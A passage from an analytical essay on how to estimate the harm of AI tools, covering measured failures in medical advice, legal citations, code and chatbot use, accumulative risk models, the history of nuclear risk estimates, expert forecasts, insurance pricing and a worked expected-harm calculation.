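The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using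 AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The group also doubted that control would be enough once AI becomes much more capable than people, and it objected to calling a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning one whose true probability might be zero. In early March 2020, some commentators similarly gave little weight to the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because the forecasts depended on unproven assumptions. It makes more sense to give an uncertain assumption a probability than to treat it as false. Another critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, points out that even if a technology's effects arrive gradually at first, it may not resemble earlier technologies later.

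Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their argument. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their answer to misuse therefore depends on resilience, and they consider the US government's record on it underwhelming. In July, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with past trends, for example because AI begins to automate AI research. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence.

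The critics seem right that adoption is fast, at least for tools that a person can use without asking an employer. But fast adoption also lets researchers test the claim that failures stay limited. Hundreds of millions of people now use these tools, so if ordinary use often caused serious harm, researchers should be able to measure it.

### Wrong medical advice

Medicine has some of the best evidence, because specialists can grade the advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is based on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians helped to rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers then tested 20 language models and 4 specialised medical tools to see which actions each recommended, with tests running until June 2026.

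Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

Doctors rarely do nothing, so it is more useful to compare doctors who have AI with doctors who lack it. In a randomised trial, 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Their plans were modestly better with it, but the physicians often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. The trial measured written plans, not patient outcomes. Still, it suggests that the tool reduces expected harm when a trained person uses it, even though the tool itself makes dangerous mistakes.

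The public may get less benefit. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and judged what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

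Working alone, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They did worse than the control group at naming conditions and about as well at choosing care. In many conversations, the user left out important symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion. The models could also be inconsistent. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly sent to emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

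People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, which is evidence against both a large benefit and a large increase in harm from the models tested. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The scenarios were also imaginary, so nobody was injured and no doctor could correct a mistake.

Omissions are also common in *IatroBench* (2026), a test of six models. Average scores for harm from missing advice ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while none of the averages for harm from bad advice exceeded 0.61. A language model produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the physicians' ratings, but both suggest that a medical answer is more likely to be dangerous for what it leaves out than for what it says. Wentworth's generator could also cause harm by leaving something out, but in medicine, doctors already know what a complete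 answer should contain.

### Invented legal citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected court decisions about material invented by AI in a public database, which passed 500 cases before the end of 2025.

The usual consequences of an invented citation are a fine, wasted time and an embarrassed lawyer, though a client can also lose an argument or a case. The mistakes in the database are almost by definition correctable, because a judge or an opponent looked for the citation and could not find it. The database leaves out invented cases that nobody looked up.

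A citation to a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's claim is harder to catch than a citation to an invented one. In a study published in 2025, Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools on about 200 difficult questions, and the tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The study didn't measure how many such errors lawyers pass on to a court.

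### Insecure code

Researchers can check each piece of AI-written code for a known flaw. Sun and colleagues' results imply that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote insecure code in 32% of tasks in already insecure projects, even when reminded about security. They tested only places in the code with a known memory error, so the rate for ordinary programming is probably much lower.

A flaw does damage only if an attacker finds and uses it. Attackers had used only about 0.5% of the flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic's searches. People wrote most of that code, and attackers may yet use more of the flaws, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI-written code. If the share for AI-written code is similar, most insecure code from AI tools causes no loss. The rare exceptions can cause large losses, because one flaw in a popular program exposes everyone who runs it, though developers can patch the flaw once somebody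 finds it.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

The harm from relying emotionally on a chatbot is the hardest to count. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that 1.2 million people a week told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, according to *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*. That was about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

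That figure measures how many vulnerable people use the chatbot. Many would have had the same thoughts without it, and a conversation may help some of them and harm others. To find out whether it helps more people than it harms, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use a chatbot.

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as by text or by voice. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants decided for themselves how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way around.

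The worst outcome is suicide, which is irreversible, and several families have sued OpenAI over deaths. Developers can still correct the product, and OpenAI reported that, by its own measure, an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

### What incident databases record

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors group together news articles about the same event. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

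The increase in recorded incidents does not show that AI became 56% more dangerous, because people also used it more. Use may have grown by more than 56%, in which case the risk per use fell. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures. They are more likely to report a bizarre or deadly failure than a missed blood test, so the database probably exaggerates the share of severe cases and badly undercounts mild ones.

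The cause of a harm is often disputed. If a person dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, a news article can establish that the conversations took place, but a court may need years to decide whether they contributed to the death. Hidden hazards don't appear in incident databases until somebody connects the harm to the tool. The databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure exist, including new kinds that developers should test for, but they can't be used to work out how often failures happen.

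### From a count to harm per million uses

To turn a count into a rate, let *C* be the number of recorded cases, *k* the share of real cases that somebody records, and *N* the number of uses in the same period. With *L* as the average loss per case:

**harm per million uses = 1,000,000 × C / (k × N) × L**

Airlines can report accidents per million flights because they log every flight and can hardly hide an accident. For AI tools, the number of failures, the number of uses, or both are usually missing.

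| Failure | What people have counted | Rate per million | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice (Wu and colleagues) | Potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of test cases | 29,000 to 246,000 cases | How often somebody follows the advice and suffers harm |
| Invented citations (Charlotin's database) | More than 500 court decisions by the end of 2025 | Unknown | How many filings lawyers prepared with AI, and how many inventions nobody noticed |
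| Insecure code (Sun and colleagues) | Flaws in 32% of tasks set in insecure projects | Unknown for ordinary use | How often ordinary tasks resemble these, and how often attackers use the flaws |
| Emotional reliance (OpenAI) | 1.2 million users a week who mention suicidal thoughts | About 1,500 weekly users | How many the chatbot made better or worse |

If lawyers had filed one million documents prepared with AI, the 500 known cases of fabricated legal citations would be a rate of 500 per million, compared with 10 per million if they had filed 50 million. Both totals are hypothetical, and the true rate also depends on how many fabricated citations went unnoticed.

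An estimate of expected harm can change greatly if it leaves out how often errors lead to losses. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates one definition of risk by multiplying a 1% chance of incorrect medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000, which gives an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. This assumes that every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. If only one in 10,000 did, the expected cost would be 50 cents per consultation.

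A low failure rate can still injure many people. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. That comes to about 500 million consultations a year, so one serious injury per million would mean 500 people injured every year. Some of those injuries would be permanent, and the victims might never learn that the advice was to blame. For those two reasons, such failures aren't ordinary, though they do far less harm than a nuclear weapon.

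### How small failures could add up

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks small failures may add up to an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses the ability to thrive. Most writers on AI have in mind what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

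Her main example is an imagined world in 2040 where several kinds of harm reinforce one another. One chain of events in it runs roughly as follows:

1. People use AI to make convincing fake videos, documents and messages. Someone who has believed one fake becomes easier to deceive with the next.
2. Journalists, courts and officials can no longer reliably tell fakes from authentic records, and the public stops trusting them.
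3. Governments increase surveillance. Citizens resist, governments tighten control in response, and democratic institutions grow weaker.
4. A shock that a healthy society would survive, such as an attack on the power grid, then sets off failures that spread from one system to another.

Society could recover from any one of the early problems if it occurred alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a similar process using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. In a complex system whose parts depend closely on each other, minor failures can interact and cause a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended.

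Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual harm and consider risks such as inequality, lost trust and the decline of the free press more important than sudden catastrophes. But they think gradual harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about companies' and governments' ordinary pursuit of their own interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that resilience is needed against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

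### Accumulation or a stable level of harm

Harm can continue every year without accumulating if people repair it as fast as it occurs. In a simple model, *D* is the damage that society has not yet repaired, measured in arbitrary points. AI failures add *s* points a year and people repair 20% of *D* each year, so *D* levels off at *s*/0.2. With *s* = 0.75, that is 3.75 points.

Now suppose that damage also weakens the ability to repair it, as when people stop trusting the officials who would organise a recovery. Let the share repaired fall by one percentage point for every point of damage:

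**yearly change in D = s − (0.20 − 0.01D) × D**

With *s* = 0.75, damage stays constant at either 5 or 15 points. It returns to 5 after small disturbances, but if a shock pushes it above 15, it keeps growing. Society can therefore absorb a shock of up to 10 points. If *s* rises to 0.99, damage settles at 9 points and the threshold for runaway growth falls to 11, so a shock of just over 2 points causes a collapse. Above *s* = 1, damage grows without limit even without a shock.

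Visible damage is not quite twice as high in the more fragile case as in the safer one, but the safety margin is four fifths smaller. Total harm is therefore a poor guide to whether a society is close to collapse. Recovery time is a better guide. After a small shock, half of the extra damage disappears in about 7 years in the safer case and about 34 years in the more fragile one.

The model is invented, but it can help researchers decide what evidence to look for. If harm is large but stable, people should recover from similar shocks about as quickly as before, and trouble in one system should not make others less able to cope. If harm is accumulating, recovery should slow down, and the same kind of shock should do more damage each time. Researchers would also need to compare places that use AI heavily with places that use it less, because trust in institutions can fall for many reasons besides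 AI.

Kasirzadeh expects temporary recoveries even as society becomes more fragile, so a single good year or healthy economic figures would be weak evidence against her hypothesis. Kapoor and Narayanan report the writer Derek Thompson's observation in 2026 that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, which is consistent with both a stable level of harm and the early stages of accumulation. Her hypothesis is also difficult to refute because she leaves open where the critical threshold lies. The studies of medical advice, legal citations, code and chatbots can't show whether harm is stable or accumulating, because they measure errors or distress over short periods and don't track how well institutions recover.

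## How rare disasters have been estimated, and how accurate the estimates were

Records of everyday failures can't show how likely an unprecedented disaster is. Physicists and engineers have faced this problem since the 1940s, and we can now compare some of their estimates with what happened.

### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

Manhattan Project scientists designing the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat could ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If these reactions heated the air faster than it cooled, each heated region would ignite the next.

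According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere by July 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the first test would wipe out all life on Earth. Edward Teller and two colleagues at Los Alamos wrote up the argument the following year. They compared the energy that the reactions could produce with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they lacked a measurement, they assumed a dangerous value, for example that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide, and still found that losses exceeded gains. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but heating enough air to the temperatures that worried them would have taken about 1,500 tonnes of bomb fuel, burned with perfect efficiency.

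They called "further work on the subject highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb.

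The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the calculated 6. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the authorities had to evacuate 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American military personnel. Fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September. The United States then made the danger area ten times larger.

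The usual explanation, which Bostrom repeats, is that the designers wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the forms of lithium in the fuel, was inert. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, fast neutrons split it into helium and tritium, and the tritium served as extra fuel.

Bates and Chadwick (2024) reject this explanation in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Scientists knew little about lithium-7 before the test, and by July 1954 their figure for how readily it produces tritium had risen more than sixfold. But modern simulations at Los Alamos show that its reactions added little to the explosion, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error in another part of the calculation, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme conditions, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.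 People can therefore draw the wrong lesson from a disaster even when experts measured it closely.

One correct calculation and one wrong one are too few to show how often experts err. If the two were independent trials, one failure in two would be consistent with any failure rate from about 1% to 99%. They also aren't a random sample, because people remember them for being dramatic. The atmosphere's survival is weak evidence that the ignition calculation was correct, because the atmosphere would have survived nine times out of ten even if the chance of ignition had been 10%. The agreement between the 1946 and 1979 calculations is much better evidence.

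The two calculations also had different purposes. To rule out ignition, physicists only had to show that losses exceeded gains, so they could assume pessimistic values for everything they didn't know. Bravo's designers needed an accurate estimate of its yield, so errors in either direction mattered. Expert calculations are more trustworthy when they rule something out even on pessimistic assumptions. An engineer might show in this way that a generator could never release enough energy at once to act as a bomb, but couldn't use the same method to estimate how many people would try to misuse it.

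### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers couldn't rule out a reactor accident, so they had to estimate its probability. They broke the accident into smaller failures that happen often enough for their rates to be measured. An event tree starts with an initial fault and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

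Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on average. The emergency cooling system has two pumps and needs only one of them. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the electrical signal that starts both fails one time in 10,000. The fault tree gives the chance that emergency cooling fails:

**(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0002**

The event tree multiplies this by the yearly chance of a broken pipe:

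**0.001 × 0.0002 = 0.0000002**

The core would therefore melt about twice in 10 million years. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, a large release of radioactivity would happen twice in 100 million years.

This result depends on the pumps failing independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause, such as a flooded basement, that also stops the other pump, the chance of losing both rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. A melted core then becomes about six times as likely, although neither pump has become less reliable.

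The formula for a tool's expected harm is a simple event tree, so shared causes can also mislead people who use it, for example when the same model designs and reviews a generator.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the accidents that followed

Early estimates of reactor risk relied on expert opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 analysis in which a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

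The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) tried to do better by using fault and event trees. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people, who spent three years and $4 million examining thousands of possible accidents. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation, or once every 200 years across the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980. They expected most meltdowns to do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant, and they put the chance of an accident costing about $1 billion at about one in a million per reactor per year.

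Rasmussen's team acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total. A later history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is more sceptical, saying that such figures were realistic only if engineers had enough data and imagination to identify the important ways a meltdown could begin.

Part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in March 1979, less than four years after the study appeared. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events worldwide in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima in Japan count as one event or three. At the rate Rasmussen's team calculated, the expected number was 0.5 to 0.75, so the actual rate was about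 4 to 10 times as high. If the estimate had been correct, the chance of three or more events would have been 1% to 4%.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the study covered American water-cooled reactors, and the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one major meltdown in a commercial plant. At the study's rate, we would expect about 0.2 meltdowns in 4,000 reactor-years, which means an 18% chance of at least one. Rasmussen's team also allowed that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five, and a rate five times higher would fit the worldwide record well.

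Experts disagreed about that margin of error. A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the team had greatly understated it, while the electricity industry's research institute thought it was perhaps too narrow, but not by as much. Later Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysts identified several kinds of failure that the 1975 team had understood less well, including failures with a shared cause. They also found new ways for operators to recover from an accident in progress, so some of the omissions had made reactors look more dangerous than they were.

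An error of a factor of ten or less is respectable for an accident that had never happened in an American commercial plant. But *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* concludes that analysts underestimated the frequency of nuclear events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

### When one accident costs more than all the others

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 nuclear accidents, each of which killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The estimates include cleanup, evacuation, lost property and other costs, plus $6 million for each death. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for almost 60% of the combined cost. Its share was the same in a later dataset of 184 events, described in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015).

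For accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, Wheatley and colleagues found that the chance of a loss greater than *x* roughly follows a Pareto distribution:

**P(loss > x) = (x / $20 million)^(−0.55)**

Under this formula, accidents that cost ten times as much are only about 3.5 times rarer, so the larger accidents contribute nearly three times as much to the expected loss. The same ratio holds at every size, so the average loss is infinite unless there is a limit on how large an accident can be.

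The cost of a nuclear accident must have a limit, since the world contains a finite amount of property, but nobody knows what the limit is. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the expected loss worldwide is about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst possible accident costs ten times as much, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a year. We can't tell from past accidents which figure is right, because the difference comes entirely from accidents that haven't happened.

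The median cost of a nuclear accident above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but extreme losses became a larger share of the total. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the industry's response to Three Mile Island prevented moderate accidents but not the worst ones. If AI developers likewise fix mainly the failures that users report, everyday mistakes could become much rarer while expected harm hardly changes.

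The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 103 accidents, and plants may have begun reporting more of the smaller ones after 1979, which would lower the median even if safety stayed the same. Wheatley and colleagues stress the "tremendous" uncertainty in their forecasts, which include a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. Specialists defend fault and event trees by pointing out that many analyses cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. On this view the method works, but engineers have often applied it to only part of the danger, which still makes their estimates of the total risk unreliable.

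### Correcting for a mistaken argument

A missing accident is one of many mistakes that can make a calculated risk too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a general correction. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

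**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)**

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the reader still considers the catastrophe unlikely and gives it a chance of one in 1,000. The total is:

**(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001**

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

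Ord and colleagues cite evidence that a one in 1,000 chance of error is optimistic. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Many such errors are harmless, so these rates don't show how often a mistake would overturn a conclusion.

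The risk if the argument is wrong, P(X|not A), is even harder to estimate. It is roughly the risk a person would assign if nobody had made the argument. If the reader in the example lowers this risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the corrected risk falls to two in a billion. The correction is therefore more useful for revealing overconfidence than for producing a reliable new estimate.

Before a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory opened, physicists considered whether its collisions could create a form of matter that would turn the whole Earth into more of itself. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

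The published argument did have a flaw. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would have been left to observe the Earth's destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues recommend combining independent arguments, so that a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of failing and don't share a mistaken assumption, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all three fail. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge and so would already have been noticed in nature, and that the survival of dense stars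 rules out any that could consume the Earth quickly.

One objection is that the correction could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so dropping the pencil seems no more likely to cause disaster than not dropping it. They also apply the correction to their own reasoning, and find that even a 10% chance that it is right should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

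Their paper also contains a mistake that supports its point. It uses Castle Bravo as an example of a faulty model, but gives the lithium explanation that Bates and Chadwick later rejected.

For AI, the correction matters most when a developer claims that a danger is extremely unlikely. It would hardly change an estimate of 10%, because a small chance of error makes little difference to a risk that is already large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny."

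### Forecasts and risk models for AI

Many analyses of AI catastrophes are structured like event trees but don't include numbers. Chin, for example, describes how a model that can help with biological weapons leads to the release of a pathogen and then to mass deaths, and notes that AI risk modelling puts less emphasis on quantification. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that rough numbers are still worth having. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. People have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgement when doing nothing is itself a choice.

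For a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to about 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and governments required DNA suppliers to screen orders.

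Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't reach that test score until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model appears to have reached it by April 2025, before the study came out. So they badly underestimated the technology, though they may also have overestimated what the score would mean. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, leading models from mid-2025 did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. These errors push the forecast in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether 1.5% is too high or too low.

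Waiting won't quickly show which figure is right. Ten years without such an epidemic would only slightly favour the lower one, because the chance of that happening is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

Experts disagree much more about the largest risks. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with an excellent record gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The institute later checked some short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the forecasters by more. But accuracy on those questions had no clear connection with people's views about extinction, so we can't tell from the results which group to trust.

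Other researchers build the estimate from smaller parts, as reactor engineers did. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine quantitative models of cyberattacks that use AI. Their inputs include the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that they succeed and the damage they do. Experts estimate how AI changes each input, guided by how well AI models perform on hacking tests. A computer then draws many random combinations of values from the ranges the experts consider plausible to produce a range of possible losses.

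That range can be very wide. Suppose, for illustration, that AI multiplies each of four inputs by between 1 and 2. The total loss could then be anywhere from unchanged to 16 times as large, even though no single input is very uncertain. Unlike epidemics, cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to check such a model within a few years.

Models of accidents are less developed. In 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapted reactor safety methods to AI. Assessors work through possible causes of harm and place each outcome in a band of likelihood and severity. This makes their assumptions easier to inspect and compare, but assessors still choose the bands by judgement, and there is no record of AI disasters to check them against.

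### How insurers price AI losses

Insurers must price uncertain losses, and they lose money when the price is too low. For an ordinary risk, the premium is roughly the chance of a claim times the average payout, plus costs and profit. If 2% of insured businesses with a chatbot make a claim each year and the average payout is $200,000, the expected payout is $4,000 per business per year.

In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for a limited kind of AI failure. The policy, developed by the company Armilla, covers businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. An insurer can test a tool when the policy starts and measure any decline, so this resembles other product insurance.

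Failures that hit many customers at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 of the chatbot customers. If their failures are independent, it should expect about 200 claims a year, costing $40 million, and the total will seldom be far from that. If they all rely on one model that has a 2% chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average yearly cost is still $40 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $2 billion in a year when the model fails.

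This helps to explain why insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American asked US regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Insurers limit what they will pay for the largest losses. Wheatley and colleagues note that, for nuclear power, governments and society have to bear losses above the limit. A premium therefore doesn't reflect how likely a disaster far above the limit is. A low price for chatbot insurance would be good evidence that ordinary failures are cheap, but not that a powerful tool has a low expected harm.

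### Choosing a comparison class

Comparing AI with airliners, reactors or ordinary software leads to very different predictions, so the choice of comparison can determine the answer. When Karnofsky compared general AI with Google Maps, Yudkowsky complained in the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* about "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's analogy with one of its own. Robin Hanson compared AI with the farming and industrial revolutions and predicted a competitive economy full of AIs. Ray Kurzweil compared it with the steady improvement of computer chips and predicted continuing benefits. Yudkowsky thought that neither would give up his comparison.

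He objected most strongly to a proposed class when AI differs from every member more than the members differ from one another, and when people cite the class to end the discussion. He preferred to work out what a particular design would do.

In a brief defence, Karnofsky disagreed about how useful such comparisons are, and asked why a pattern that had held for so much software should reverse for general AI. The question is fair, because a long record is evidence even if the new case differs from it in some ways. Another commenter added that people can also win an argument by insisting that only low-level details count, which lets them ignore how similar things have turned out.

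Yudkowsky's complaint applies most strongly to using one comparison to predict everything about AI. A comparison is easier to defend when people use it for only one part of the estimate and can say where it might fail.

| Comparison | What it can help to estimate | Where it might fail for a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Airline accidents | How quickly the hazard rate falls as people learn | A first disaster may come without smaller accidents to learn from |
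| Reactor accidents | How much of the total loss comes from the worst cases | Nobody can copy a reactor accident, but anyone can copy a design |
| Software flaws | How well people contain a danger once they know of it | A patch may not exist |
| Laboratory trials with novices | How much AI helps someone to cause damage | An unknown technology may need different skills and materials |

Working through a particular design in detail, as Yudkowsky preferred, can still miss the accident that matters. Rasmussen's team examined reactors in far more detail than anyone can yet examine a future AI, yet the record of accident costs showed that such analyses had greatly underestimated how often losses occur. No comparison supplies a rate for the garage fusion generator, because nobody has ever published plans for a useful household machine that turned out to be a nuclear weapon.

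## Calculating the expected value of a powerful tool

None of the comparisons gives a rate for hidden disasters, so an estimate of a tool's expected harm has to combine measurements with guesses. The calculation can still show which guesses matter. A tool's expected harm is the sum of *N* × *h* × *u* × *d* × *L* calculated once for everyday failures and once for a rare disaster.

### A base case

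Suppose people use a tool a trillion times a year, which is roughly a billion people using it three times a day. Suppose also that a million of those uses are open-ended requests for new designs.

| Factor | Everyday failures | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, uses a year | 1 trillion (assumed) | 1 million (assumed) |
| *h*, chance that an answer contains the hazard | 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 1 in 1 million (assumed) |
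| *u*, chance that it gets past everyone | 0.2 (based on tests of AI code review) | 0.1 (assumed) |
| *d*, chance that it then does damage | 0.005 (based on the use of known software flaws) | 0.001 (assumed) |
| *L*, average loss | $100 (assumed) | $100 trillion (assumed) |
| **Expected yearly harm** | **$100 million** | **$10 billion** |

In the everyday column, one use in a million does harm. The value of *u* is close to the 21% of flaws that models missed in Blain and Noiseux's experiment, so using it means assuming the developer automatically reviews every answer. The value of *d* comes from VulnCheck's count of flaws that attackers had used. Both values are based on software, so medical advice would need different ones.

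The rare disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and every number used to calculate that chance is a guess. It would cost about $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, $100 trillion is equivalent to 10 million deaths.

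Few people have published an estimate of this kind for a specific danger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers lone attackers who make a virus. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion of harm, which is ten times the harm from the disaster in the base case.

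Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimate and reached similar medians, but they were very uncertain. The result depends on the assumed rise of 10 percentage points, and the Active Site trial found no such rise among novices. Graduates using newer models might do better, but nobody has shown a rise that large.

### The break-even probability

The two columns of the base case are equal when the yearly chance of disaster, *p*, satisfies:

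**p × $100 trillion = $100 million, so p = 1 in a million**

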